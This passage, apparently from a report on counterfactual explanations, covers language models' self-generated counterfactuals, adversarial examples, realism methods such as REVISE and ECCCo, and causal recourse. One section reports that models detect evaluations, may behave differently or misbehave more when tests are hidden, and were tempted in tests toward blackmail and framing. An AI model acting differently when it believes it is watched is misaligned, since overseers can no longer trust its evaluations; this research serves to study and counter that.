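To measure how far a counterfactual overshoots, a researcher has to know the nearest valid one. This is impossible with free text, because nobody can try every possible edit. Mayne and colleagues avoided the problem by using tables small enough to test completely. One task was to judge from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there were 1,920 possible people. The other two tasks used four features each. One was to judge whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, with 1,600 possible combinations, and the other was to judge whether a patient had heart disease, with 1,936. The researchers used a template to turn each row into text and had the language model decide every case, which gave them its entire decision boundary. The model's accuracy about incomes or houses didn't matter,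 because they were studying its knowledge of its own decisions.

For each row, they then asked the model to revise the data so that its answer would have been the opposite. In the unconstrained version they asked for nothing more. In the minimal version they asked for the smallest change that would fall just across the model's own decision boundary, and explained Gower's distance. They looked up the model's earlier decision on the revised row, which amounts to a fresh-context test. For each valid counterfactual they calculated the excess distance:

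Excess distance = d(original, proposed input) − d(original, nearest valid input)

In the loan example, raising income to 200 gives a Gower distance of (160/200)/3 ≈ 0.267. The excess distance is therefore 0.267 − 0.0375 ≈ 0.23, which is 23% of the largest possible distance, 1.

The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 distillations, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of counterfactuals that were valid, then the mean excess distance of the valid ones.

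| Task | Seven-model average, unconstrained | Seven-model average, minimal | o3, unconstrained | o3, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% / 0.13 | 36% / 0.02 | 100% / 0.16 | 50% / 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% / 0.36 | 20% / 0.03 | 100% / 0.42 | 40% / 0.01 |
| Heart disease | 98% / 0.36 | 27% / 0.02 | 100% / 0.50 | 32% / 0.02 |

When o3 wasn't asked for a small change, its counterfactuals always switched its decision, as it said they would, but they overshot by 16% to 50% of the data's span. When it had to raise a house's value above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the table (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) 46% of the time. An overseer learns almost nothing from that about where o3's decision changes. When a small change was requested, most counterfactuals failed to switch the decision. Models found a nearest valid input in only 3%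 of attempts without the request and 15% of attempts with it, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

The low excess distances in the minimal columns make the models look better than they are, because they exclude every failure. A model that always made the smallest possible edit would succeed only on rows next to the boundary, and its excess distance there would be close to zero. Mayne and colleagues think this explains much of the pattern. They also note that their measure doesn't show how far the invalid counterfactuals fell short.

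Asking for the smallest change would itself cause some loss of validity. A model that aimed exactly at its decision boundary, and misjudged it equally often in either direction, would give valid counterfactuals about half the time. The averages of 20% to 36% are lower, so the models tended to stop short of the boundary. But the experiment tested only the two extremes. It didn't ask for the smallest change that the model was confident would work. A sensible overseer would ask for this, and it might well have produced a better compromise.

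The pattern held in several other checks. Rewording the requests in 20 ways made little difference to Llama 3.3 70B on house prices, and sampling at temperature 1 made little difference to the models overall. Under Gower's distance, two weighted distances and one based on similarity of meaning between texts, Llama's counterfactuals were valid 100% of the time when unconstrained and 12% to 15% of the time when they had to be minimal. The paper labels this comparison as house prices, but its Gower figures match the income results, so it may come from the simpler income task.

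### Why the models miss

Mayne and colleagues tested three possible causes. One was that the boundary might be unstable, so that a counterfactual could fail by chance. They asked Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 wordings, at temperature 1. Its decisions were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals were invalid under all 50 wordings. Instability therefore explains few of the failures, at least for that model and task.

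Another possible cause was poor arithmetic, so the researchers gave each model a house and four alternatives and asked which alternative was nearest under Gower's distance. Guessing would score 25%. The four models that answer without extended reasoning scored between 58% and 72%, so arithmetic may have limited them. The three reasoning models scored between 98% and 100%. One of them, o3, made no mistakes in 1,000 trials but produced valid minimal counterfactuals for only 40% of houses, so its failures had another cause.

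That left self-prediction, a model's ability to work out what it would decide on another input. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of the reasoning traces that the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote for the house task. The model compared candidate changes and calculated their distances correctly, but it treated the task as a question about house prices and never tried to predict its own answer for the revised house.

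A six-step plan then required the model to propose a revision, predict how it would answer if it saw that revision in a new conversation, and move the revision closer to the original or further away accordingly. The model had to test at least five candidates this way before choosing the nearest valid one. Validity rose only from 21% to 23%, and the mean excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033. In one trace, the model worked out that taking 500 square feet off a 10,000-square-foot house was the smallest available change, then decided that this would probably be enough to bring the price below the threshold. The model's predictions of its own answers were often wrong.

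All seven of these models had also been released by April 2025, and no rerun on newer models appears to have been published. An overseer who plans to rely on a model's self-generated counterfactuals could easily repeat the experiment on that model.

The most closely related later evidence comes from Kalyvas and colleagues, who also used older models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They asked the models for minimal edits to texts and measured closeness as 1 minus the share of the text that changed. An unedited text gets a perfect score on this measure, so closeness means little without validity. When the researchers told a one-billion-parameter Llama model to name the decisive words in a film review and change only those, its edits scored 0.83 for closeness but reversed only 3.5% of its verdicts. For the largest Qwen model, the same instruction raised closeness from 0.78 to 0.89 and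 cut reversals from 94% to 83%, a milder form of the trade-off that Mayne and colleagues found.

The two studies seem to conflict on whether more capable models do better. Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models reversed their own decisions far more often, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between size and success, while Mayne and colleagues saw no clear benefit from greater ability. However, the first study included models as small as 1 billion parameters, while the open models in the second started at 27 billion. A model can also easily change more of a film review than necessary without anyone noticing. An example in the prompts of Kalyvas and colleagues replaces "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" with praise on all three counts. The verdict switches, but reversing one criticism might have been enough, and a closeness score can't show whether it would have been.

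An overseer who can run the model can often correct a counterfactual that overshoots. If the model proposes an income of 200 for our applicant, the overseer tries 120, halfway between 40 and 200, and gets an approval. An income of 80 is also approved, but 60 is rejected, so the next try is 70. Each run halves the gap between the highest rejected and the lowest approved income, and after eight runs the gap is 160/2⁸ = 0.625, or $625. This method doesn't work for a counterfactual that falls short, because the model makes the same decision at both incomes. Asking for a valid counterfactual and shrinking it afterwards is therefore safer than asking for a minimal one. The result is a point on the decision boundary, though not necessarily the nearest one.

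Text has no halfway point between two wordings, but a model can revise its edits in response to feedback. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) used feedback on the model's confidence and on which parts of the input had influenced it, along with comments in natural language. The method balanced validity and small edits better than three earlier ones.

### When the nearest change is an adversarial example

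A search for the nearest valid input may return an adversarial example, which is an input altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In a well-known case, an image classifier classified a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. Attackers look for a small change that alters the output, and Wachter and colleagues define the search for a counterfactual the same way. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call counterfactuals and adversarial examples formally equivalent and say that the difference lies in their meaning. A person can understand "a higher income" as an explanation, but not a list of altered pixels.

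Freiesleben disagrees that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same thing, because an adversarial example has to be misclassified. If a program read handwritten digits without ever making a mistake, altering a 3 until it really was a 9 would still produce a counterfactual, but no adversarial example would exist. Whether a counterfactual is adversarial therefore depends on the correct answer, which a search algorithm doesn't have.

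Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, prove how close the methods are. For a model that is linear around the input, and with suitable settings, the Wachter method and two standard attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, all arrive at the same change:

δ = (m / ‖w‖²) · w

Here w is the list of the model's weights, ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares, and m is the gap between the current score and the target. For our applicant, with postcode held fixed, w is (0.04, −0.05) and m is 0.9. The formula raises her income by 8.8 and lowers her debt by 11.0, which leaves her with a debt of about −$1,000. Restricting the search to realistic inputs would prevent that, but it wouldn't distinguish recourse from adversarial attacks. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that a recourse method and an attack can also have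 the same objective when both search with a model of realistic data.

The problem grows with the number of features. Suppose a score has 1,000 features with a weight of 0.03 each, and an input scores 0.9 below the threshold. Changing one feature by 30 closes the gap, and so does changing every feature by 0.03. The sum of absolute changes is 30 in both cases. The straight-line distance (the square root of the summed squares) is 30 for the single change but only 0.03 × √1000 ≈ 0.95 for the spread-out change. A search that uses straight-line distance will therefore return a thousand changes too small for anyone to notice. Freiesleben adds that training images cover only a tiny fraction of possible images. The nearest input with a different label is likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the model is unreliable on such inputs.

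His loan example shows why applicants and auditors should treat such results differently. An applicant gets her loan by claiming to have two more pets than she does, a claim the bank probably won't check. A recourse tool shouldn't recommend this. Even if she bought the pets, she would be no more likely to repay, and the advice would stop working once the bank fixed the fault. For an auditor, "with two more pets you would have been approved" is an excellent counterfactual because it is true and shows that the model relies on something it shouldn't. A tool that filtered out adversarial results to protect applicants would hide the fault from the auditor.

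It is less clear how much an adversarial result reveals about a model's ordinary decisions. Freiesleben describes a continuing dispute about why adversarial examples exist. On one account, models learn patterns that predict the right label but that people don't use. If so, an adversarial counterfactual can reveal what the model ordinarily relies on. Other accounts attribute adversarial examples to regions with little or no data, in which case they mostly show how the model behaves on inputs it will rarely receive.

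An auditor can partly tell these apart by making the same change to other inputs. If two extra pets raise the scores of most applicants, the model has a general fault. If a pattern of altered pixels changes the decision on one image and no other, the auditor has learned that this decision was fragile, but not what usually determines the model's decisions.

With language models too, a small edit can point to an intelligible cause. In one case from Karvonen and colleagues, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline. The prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", and when the investigator changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love", the story stayed a comedy. But small edits can also change a main character's name from Sarah to Anna for no apparent reason. Karvonen and colleagues screened such cases out of their evaluation because they didn't expect anyone to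 be able to predict them. For an overseer, an unexplained change to a name is harmless, but the same instability in a loan decision would be worth reporting.

### What one-feature edits miss

Changing one feature at a time gives the clearest attribution, but it can miss features that matter. If our applicant either moves to postcode A or clears her debt, her score rises from −0.9 to −0.4 and the bank still rejects her. If she does both, her score is 1.6 − 0 + 0.5 − 2 = 0.1 and the bank approves her on her present income. An auditor who tried each feature separately and saw only the decisions would conclude that only income mattered. An auditor who could see the scores would have noticed the effects of postcode and debt as well.

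Scores don't help when features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. Suppose the bank drops the bonus for postcode A and instead takes 1 point off anyone in postcode B with a debt above 20. Our applicant owes 10, so changing her postcode doesn't affect even her score. Raising her debt to 30 lowers the score by 2 points, and the auditor would naturally attribute the whole drop to debt. But changing both her debt and her postcode lowers it by only 1 point. So half of the 2-point drop came from her living in postcode B, which no single change to the original application could have shown.

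In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier tests of language models' explanations because most varied one concept at a time and so couldn't show whether an explanation captured how concepts combine. In their main tests, they used pairs of real cases that differed in up to two features. In a side experiment with Qwen3-32B, they allowed up to one, three or five differences, and the model's explanations became less useful for predicting its answers as the limit rose. An explanation that predicts a model's answers well under one-feature edits may therefore predict them poorly under larger changes.

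The number of feature combinations to test grows quickly. A model with 20 features has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, even before the auditor chooses which values to try. An auditor who starts from a valid counterfactual that changes several features has fewer tests to run, because they only need to cover combinations of those changes. Two changes give four versions to run, including the original and the full counterfactual, while ten give 1,024. Sparsity therefore saves the auditor work and makes it practical to test every combination and see which changes the decision depended on.

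## Plausibility: whether the changed input must be realistic

The straight-line search in the last section raised our applicant's income by $8,800 and left her with a debt of about −$1,000. No applicant has a negative debt. A tool can exclude that value with a simple limit, but unrealistic combinations of values are harder to exclude. A bank gets applications from 19-year-olds and from people with 20 years of work experience, but never from a 19-year-old with 20 years of work experience. Recourse researchers therefore ask for plausibility, meaning the changed input should be likely under the distribution of real data.

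An applicant needs the changed input to be realistic, since she can't become a person who couldn't exist. It is less clear that an overseer does, because the distribution of real data describes applicants, not the model the overseer is asking about.

### How recourse methods enforce realism

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) give two reasons in *FACE* for keeping counterfactuals close to real data. Classifiers tend to be less reliable where training examples are sparse, especially near a decision boundary, so an applicant who follows advice that moves her into such a region may get the loan and then default. An applicant may also have no practical way to follow the advice. A low-skilled worker told to double her salary, for example, may first need to acquire skills.

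Their method treats each training case as a point and links the points that lie close together. Each link has a cost:

cost(i, j) = −log p̂(midpoint of xᵢ and xⱼ) × ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

Here p̂ is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how densely real cases surround the link's midpoint, and the second factor is the link's length. The method then finds the path with the lowest total weight from the person to a real case that the model puts in the target class with enough confidence and that has enough other cases around it. A link's weight per unit of length is 0.69 where the density is 0.5 and 4.61 where it is 0.01, so the method will choose a path through the denser region even if it is more than six times as long. When Poyiadzi and colleagues ran it on images of handwritten digits, the path from a 0 to an 8 went through other zeros that looked increasingly like an 8.

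An auditor has no use for the path to the changed input, because the model processes only the changed input itself. That input is a real case, so it can also lie well past the decision boundary.

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, use a second model to keep the search realistic. Their method, REVISE, usually relies on a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a case into a short list of numbers, z, and the decoder G turns such a list back into a case. After training on the same data as the classifier, the decoder mostly produces cases that resemble the data. REVISE encodes the person's case, then adjusts z in small steps until the classifier f approves the decoded result:

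min over z: ℓ(f(G(z)), 1) + λ · c(x, G(z))

The loss ℓ falls as the classifier's output moves towards 1 (approval), and c is the distance from the original case x. The formula is close to that of Wachter and colleagues, except that the search can return only what the decoder can produce.

The counterfactuals are therefore only as realistic as the decoder's outputs. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a credit card client whom a model expects to default. The method of Ustun and colleagues raised the client's latest payment from 80 to 6,010, which Joshi and colleagues consider unrealistic. REVISE, applied to a neural network, made smaller changes to seven features. But it gave the client a latest bill of about 2,060 and a highest bill in the past six months of about 1,549, a contradiction that Joshi and colleagues point out. It also cut the latest payment to zero.

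In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual justified if one can move from it in small steps to a training case that the model correctly puts in the same class, without the model's decision changing on the way. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region where the model gives the target decision without any correctly classified training case to support it.

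Laugel and colleagues looked for pockets around each test case, out to the nearest correctly classified case of another class. Depending on the data and the model, between 29% and 81% of test cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual within that range. The highest figure came from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, trained on data about reoffending. For that model, an average of 27% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features as our loan model does, has no such pockets.

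Laugel and colleagues argue that a doctor would find an explanation useless, if not dangerous, if it were unconnected to any existing medical case. But someone auditing the diagnostic tool would want to know about the isolated region of inputs where that explanation lies, because a future patient might fall into it. Their test is useful to an auditor for labelling each counterfactual, while a recourse tool would use it to decide which ones to discard.

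### Realism that the model never learned

REVISE raises a further problem for an auditor because two models shape the explanation. Suppose the bank's files also record whether applicants own their homes. The bank's model ignores this, but most approved applicants are owners, so an autoencoder trained on these files will tend to turn a renter into an owner as it raises her income. The result is valid and realistic, but it leads the auditor to suspect a feature that has no effect on the decision. In the credit card example, the auditor can't tell whether the latest payment fell to zero because the classifier responds to low payments or because the decoder associates them with the other changes.

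In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, the central objection of Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) is that relying on a separate model of the data to learn what realistic cases look like can make a counterfactual look sensible even if the audited model has learned nothing sensible. They illustrate this with a simple classifier of handwritten digits and three ways of turning a 9 into a 7. The Wachter method returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9, a method that looks for confident predictions returned something like an adversarial example, and REVISE returned an image much more like a real 7. The classifier called all three a 7 with high confidence, so validity can't show which best represents what it has learned.

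They propose two definitions, where y⁺ is the target class and θ stands for the model's parameters:

- Plausible: x′ ∼ p(x | y⁺). The counterfactual could be a sample from the real cases in the target class.
- Faithful: x′ ∼ p_θ(x | y⁺). The counterfactual could be a sample from the target class as the model has learned it.

The second needs explaining, because a classifier normally labels inputs rather than producing them. But before it assigns a label, it computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. Altmeyer and colleagues define an input's energy as the negative of its logit for the target class, and treat inputs with lower energy as more likely. To draw a sample, they start from a random input and repeatedly adjust it towards lower energy, adding random noise at each step.

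Their method, ECCCo, searches for the input x′ that minimizes a sum of four terms:

L(x′, y⁺) + λ₁ · cost(x′) + λ₂ · E_θ(x′ | y⁺) + λ₃ · Ω(x′)

The first term, L, is the usual classification loss. It falls as the model's confidence that x′ belongs to the target class rises, so minimising it moves the search towards a valid counterfactual. The cost term is the distance from the original input, as in the Wachter method. The energy term, E_θ, moves x′ towards inputs that are typical of the class according to the model itself.

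The last term, Ω, penalizes uncertainty. It uses conformal prediction, which tests the model on examples held back from training and gives each new input a set of labels that it can't rule out at a chosen error rate. If the set for a loan application contains both "approve" and "reject", the penalty is high. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set how much each term counts, and Altmeyer and colleagues chose them by trying many combinations.

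To compare methods, they measured a counterfactual's implausibility as its average distance from real examples of the target class, and its unfaithfulness as its average distance from samples drawn from the model. Lower is better for both. The table gives results on California Housing, a dataset of house prices, for two kinds of model. The first is an ensemble of ordinary neural networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs), which averages their predictions. The second is an ensemble of joint energy models, which are trained both to classify examples and to generate realistic ones.

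| Method | MLPs: implausibility | MLPs: unfaithfulness | Joint energy models: implausibility | Joint energy models: unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 1.13 | 4.04 | 0.99 | 1.71 |
| REVISE | 0.58 | 3.96 | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| ECCCo | 1.94 | 3.69 | 0.69 | 1.40 |

For the MLPs, ECCCo's unfaithfulness score is 0.27 (about 7%) lower than REVISE's, but its counterfactuals are more than three times as far from real data. The gap in unfaithfulness is over three times the standard deviation that the paper reports for either score, so it is probably real, though small. REVISE also scores slightly better than the Wachter method, which uses no second model. If relying on a second model for realism badly damaged faithfulness in this sense, REVISE should have scored worse. For the joint energy models, REVISE and ECCCo are level.

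Comparing the two models gives better evidence for the objection. REVISE's implausibility is 0.58 for one and 0.59 for the other, although only the joint energy models had been trained to represent the data. An auditor judging the models by how realistic REVISE's counterfactuals were would see no difference between them. ECCCo's output reflects the difference, since its implausibility falls from 1.94 to 0.69 for the joint energy models.

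### How far to trust the faithfulness score

ECCCo has an advantage on this measure because it minimizes the same energy that is used to generate the samples it is judged against. Altmeyer and colleagues also acknowledge that the results depend on the choice of distance, that drawing the samples requires access to the model's gradients, and that ECCCo sometimes overshoots when minimizing energy.

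The definition may be a bigger problem for an auditor, as the loan model shows. If we treat the model's score as the logit for approval, the likelihood of an input is proportional to e^score. An income of $200,000 scores 5.5 points more than one of $62,500, so it is about 245 (e^5.5) times as likely. Under this definition, the most typical approved applicant is the richest one the application form allows. This happens because the model has learned what separates approvals from rejections, but not how many people earn $200,000.

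The counterfactual at $62,500 shows exactly where the decision switches, yet by this definition it is less faithful than one at $200,000, which shows almost nothing about the switch. The uncertainty penalty also disfavors counterfactuals near the decision boundary, because a model is usually least certain there. ECCCo therefore shows what the model treats as a typical approval. An auditor may want to know that, particularly to find out whether the model has learned anything sensible about the world, but it is not the same as knowing what determined one applicant's rejection.

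Since 2023, part of the same group has tried to change the models. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) generate counterfactuals while training the classifier and penalize the classifier when these differ from real examples of the target class. They also use unfinished counterfactuals as adversarial examples and train the classifier to resist them. This reduced implausibility by up to 90% and made the models more robust to attack. The method gives a developer realistic counterfactuals without a second model to make them look plausible, but it can't help an auditor who must examine a model as it stands.

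Other recent methods still take their realism from a separate model. Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, first learn a distribution p⁺ of favourable cases, then reweight it towards cases near the applicant:

p̃(x) ∝ p⁺(x) · exp(−δ‖x − x⁻‖₁ − ν‖x − x⁻‖₀)

Here x⁻ is the rejected application, and δ and ν set the preference for small changes and for few changes, respectively. The method uses the classifier only afterwards, to discard samples not classified as approved. *CounterFlow* (2026) likewise trains a separate generative model to make its image counterfactuals realistic. The 2023 objection applies to both methods, but it matters much less to an applicant, who wants a realistic target and doesn't need to know which model made it realistic.

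### Realistic and persuasive

Realism and persuasiveness are separate properties of a counterfactual. "With two more pets you would have been approved" describes an ordinary applicant but sounds absurd as a reason. "With 20 years of work experience you would have been approved" sounds like a good reason but is unrealistic if the applicant is 19. A program can estimate realism from the data alone, whereas persuasiveness depends on what people expect a good reason to look like.

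In their study of self-generated counterfactuals, Kalyvas and colleagues measured something close to persuasiveness by calculating what share of a model's edits fell on words that human annotators had already marked as evidence for the right answer. They tested ten models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on judging film reviews and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

Larger models also did better on this measure. Each doubling in size went with about 12 percentage points more reversals of the model's own decisions and 3 points more overlap with the human evidence. The trend in reversals can't continue for long, since the largest Qwen model already reversed 94% of its decisions in each task with the basic prompt. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions. That may be right, but larger models may instead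 judge film reviews more as people do, so edits that would persuade a person would also work on them.

Comparing their three prompts helps to separate the two. The rationale-guided prompt, which had the model name the decisive words and change only those, produced the smallest edits in 15 of 20 settings and matched human evidence most closely in 15 of 20. When the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model edited film reviews, switching from the basic prompt to this one raised the overlap with human evidence from 43% to 60% but lowered the rate of successful reversals from 92% to 82%.

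The paper concludes that rationale guidance lowers the share of reversals, but its detailed results are mixed. Rationale guidance beat the basic prompt in 11 of 20 settings, mostly with smaller models, but did worse for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks. In 13 of 20 settings, it also did worse than the prompt that continued the original conversation. An overseer can at least conclude that matching human reasoning more closely does not guarantee that an edit will work.

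An overseer shouldn't try to maximize that match anyway. Suppose a model labels a review negative, but labels it positive when the director's name is replaced. No annotator would have marked the name as evidence, so this edit would score zero for overlap. An overseer who ranked counterfactuals by how reasonable they look would put it last, even though, like the two extra pets, it would be the most useful one in the set.

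### Inputs that look like tests

The case for realism is stronger when an overseer wants to know how a model will behave in use. A bank gains little from learning how its model treats an applicant with 40 children. A language model may also detect that an odd input is a test and respond differently as a result.

Language models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models a total of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which came from tests. It scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

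Those models had been asked directly, but a model may also notice a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activations of six open-weight models distinguished test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to one set of test prompts gave no sign that it had noticed. An overseer who searches the responses for remarks such as "this seems to be a test" will miss many cases. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, had earlier used this kind of internal measure on Llama 3.3 70B and found that existing safety tests looked artificial.

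A model's ability to recognize a test matters to an overseer only if recognizing the test changes what the model does. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that it sometimes does. The model may try to pass the test, or it may comply more readily with a harmful request because the consequences don't seem real. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more.

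Anthropic declined to give full results for scenarios designed to tempt Claude Haiku 4.5 into blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes (report quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often said that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real situation. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voices this suspicion significantly more often than earlier models.

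Still, an overseer can't conclude that a model changed its behaviour just because it recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between the two, though it studied the behavioural effect in depth in just one model.

These studies used whole test scenarios, whereas a counterfactual can start from an input that the model received in real use and change only a small part of it. The edit can still make the input unrealistic. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether an AI agent would have deleted a folder if it had thought no one was watching. Adding the sentence "No one is monitoring this session" to its instructions may suggest a test, because real instructions seldom include such a sentence. If the agent then behaves well, the overseer can't tell whether monitoring makes no difference or the agent suspected a test. Removing a routine notice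 that the session is logged would be less conspicuous.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of tests depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. The overseer should therefore ask whether anyone would really give the model this task, as well as whether the files and names look authentic. To check how convincing their tests were, researchers in the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) ran test scenarios and tasks from real use through the same simulated environments, and measured how well models could tell the two apart when asked.

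An overseer can also check whether an edit has made an input look more like a test. The overseer asks the model, in a new conversation for each version, how likely the input is to be a test. If the edited version gets a much higher rating, the model's decision may have changed because the input looked like a test, not because of the feature under study. Li and colleagues found that questions that worked well for one model could do little better than chance with another, so the overseer should try several questions. Equal ratings are reassuring, but they don't prove that the model treated the two inputs alike when it wasn't asked about tests.

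### What a realism filter hides

Requiring realistic inputs can remove the only evidence of a fault. Suppose the bank has never had an applicant from postcode A who earned less than $80,000. An applicant in postcode B with an income of 52 and a debt of 10 scores 2.08 − 0.5 + 0 − 2 = −0.42 and is rejected. In postcode A she would score 0.08 and be approved, so changing only her postcode switches the decision. But a filter trained on the bank's data would discard this counterfactual because no one like her has applied from postcode A. The filter would keep a changed input with an income of 80 in postcode A, but the bank would approve that income in either postcode, so the auditor would see no sign that postcode mattered.

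When features usually occur together in real data, an auditor often needs inputs that combine them in unusual ways to tell their effects on the model apart. These inputs are informative because they break the usual pattern, which also makes them rare.

Rare inputs can also describe real people. Asemota and Hooker (2024), in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that researchers have no agreed measure of plausibility and often use closeness to dense data as a substitute. If a model's inputs include ethnicity, the data will be densest around the majority, and minorities may get worse explanations. Asemota and Hooker propose comparing the suggested change with changes people have actually made over time. This suits recourse, which depends on what a particular person could become. But an auditor looking for discrimination needs evidence about minorities, and filtering by density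 disproportionately removes it.

Other inputs don't describe a realistic person but still reach the model. If a clerk types our applicant's income as 40,000, forgetting that the form expects thousands, her score is 1,600 − 0.5 + 0 − 2 = 1,597.5, and the bank approves her. No realistic counterfactual would reveal that the model accepts an income of $40 million without any check. Attackers look for such inputs. Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) note that realistic counterfactuals can be generated even for models that are highly vulnerable to unrealistic ones. An auditor who sees only realistic counterfactuals can therefore mistake a fragile model for a sound one.

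An auditor of a loan model can therefore search for counterfactuals without excluding unrealistic ones, then estimate how realistic each result is. A counterfactual similar to thousands of real cases is relevant to the bank's daily decisions, while one far from any real case is relevant to how the model handles errors, attacks and unusual applicants.

A language model may react to the strangeness of an input, so the test may not show how it would behave in normal use. If an agent refuses to leak a password in an obviously staged scene, the overseer has learned little about what it would do at work, and should repeat the test in a setting the agent might meet there. A strange input can still reveal a real weakness that an attacker could use, such as when the agent leaks the password only if a message contains a bizarre sequence of symbols.

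## Causal consistency: causes in the world and causes in the model

A counterfactual explanation might tell a rejected loan applicant that she would have got the loan if she were the same age but had a master's degree instead of a high school diploma. Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, use this case to show how a counterfactual can break the causal links between features. Causal consistency excludes this counterfactual because a degree takes years to earn, so her age would have to rise too.

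An auditor may want the comparison that this criterion excludes. Comparing two applicants of the same age who differ only in whether they have a master's degree shows how the degree affects the model's output. If the applicant with the master's is also six years older, the auditor can't tell whether the model responded to her degree or her age.

Shmueli and colleagues class counterfactual explanations as correlational because a predictive model learns correlations from its training data. This fairly describes what the model has learned about the world. But the model's inputs do cause its outputs, and an overseer can show this by changing an input and running the model again.

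### Pearl's three steps

A structural causal model describes how features come about in the world. It has one equation per feature, which calculates that feature from the features that directly influence it and from background conditions, which are all the influences not represented as features. A causal graph omits the equations and shows each direct influence as an arrow.

Suppose people who earn more pay off their debts faster, so that among the bank's applicants

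Debt = 20 − 0.2 × income + u

where u stands for everything else that affects a person's debt, such as rent or luck. This equation is about the applicants, and the bank's model plays no part in it. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed the framework, calculates what would have happened to a particular person in three steps:

1. Infer the background conditions. Someone with our applicant's income of 40 would owe 12 if u were 0. She owes 10, so her u is −2.
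2. Intervene. Set her income to a new value, say 58, whatever normally determines it, and leave the equation for debt alone.
3. Recompute. Her debt becomes 20 − 11.6 − 2 = 6.4.

The first step makes the answer specific to her. A typical person earning 58 would owe 8.4, but she owes 2 less than is typical at any income. Intervening on a variable changes only that variable and its effects, so if a relative paid off her debt, her income would stay at 40.

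### From feature changes to interventions

With an income of 58 and a debt of 6.4, she scores 2.32 − 0.32 + 0 − 2 = 0, and the bank approves. Each extra unit of income adds 0.04 to her score directly and another 0.01 by lowering her debt. To make up the 0.9 she was short, she therefore needs a raise of 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, less than the 22.5 found by the search in the first section.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) make this argument in *Algorithmic Recourse*. Earlier methods found the nearest counterfactual and treated each difference from the person's current features as a change to make. Karimi and colleagues prove that making those changes is guaranteed to produce the intended result only if the changed features don't influence any others. Otherwise, other features change too, and the person doesn't end up matching the counterfactual. Our applicant would earn $4,500 more than she needed.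 If people borrowed 0.2 more for each extra 1 of income, the same raise of 22.5 would take her debt to 14.5 and her score to −0.225, and the bank would reject her again.

Their method therefore searches over interventions for the set of actions that would change the model's decision with the least effort, using Pearl's three steps to work out the consequences. In their example, a model approves a loan if salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000, and a person has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000. The nearest counterfactual adds $5,000 to the balance. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is just enough for approval. By the paper's measure of effort, which divides each change by the feature's range, the raise takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 to the balance directly.

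They also tried the method on 50 people from a German credit dataset whom a model had judged to be bad credit risks. Acting on the nearest counterfactual took on average 39% more effort than the best intervention when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. One 32-year-old man could change the model's decision by waiting six years, or by waiting one year and asking for $800 less. These savings in effort are real only if the causal equations, which the researchers fitted with a simple linear regression, are right.

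### Which features an auditor should hold fixed

An auditor who enters an income of 58 and leaves the debt at 10 gets a score of −0.18, a rejection.

| Change to the application | Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise of 18, debt falls as it would in the world | 58 | 6.4 | 0 |
| Raise of 18, debt stays the same | 58 | 10 | −0.18 |
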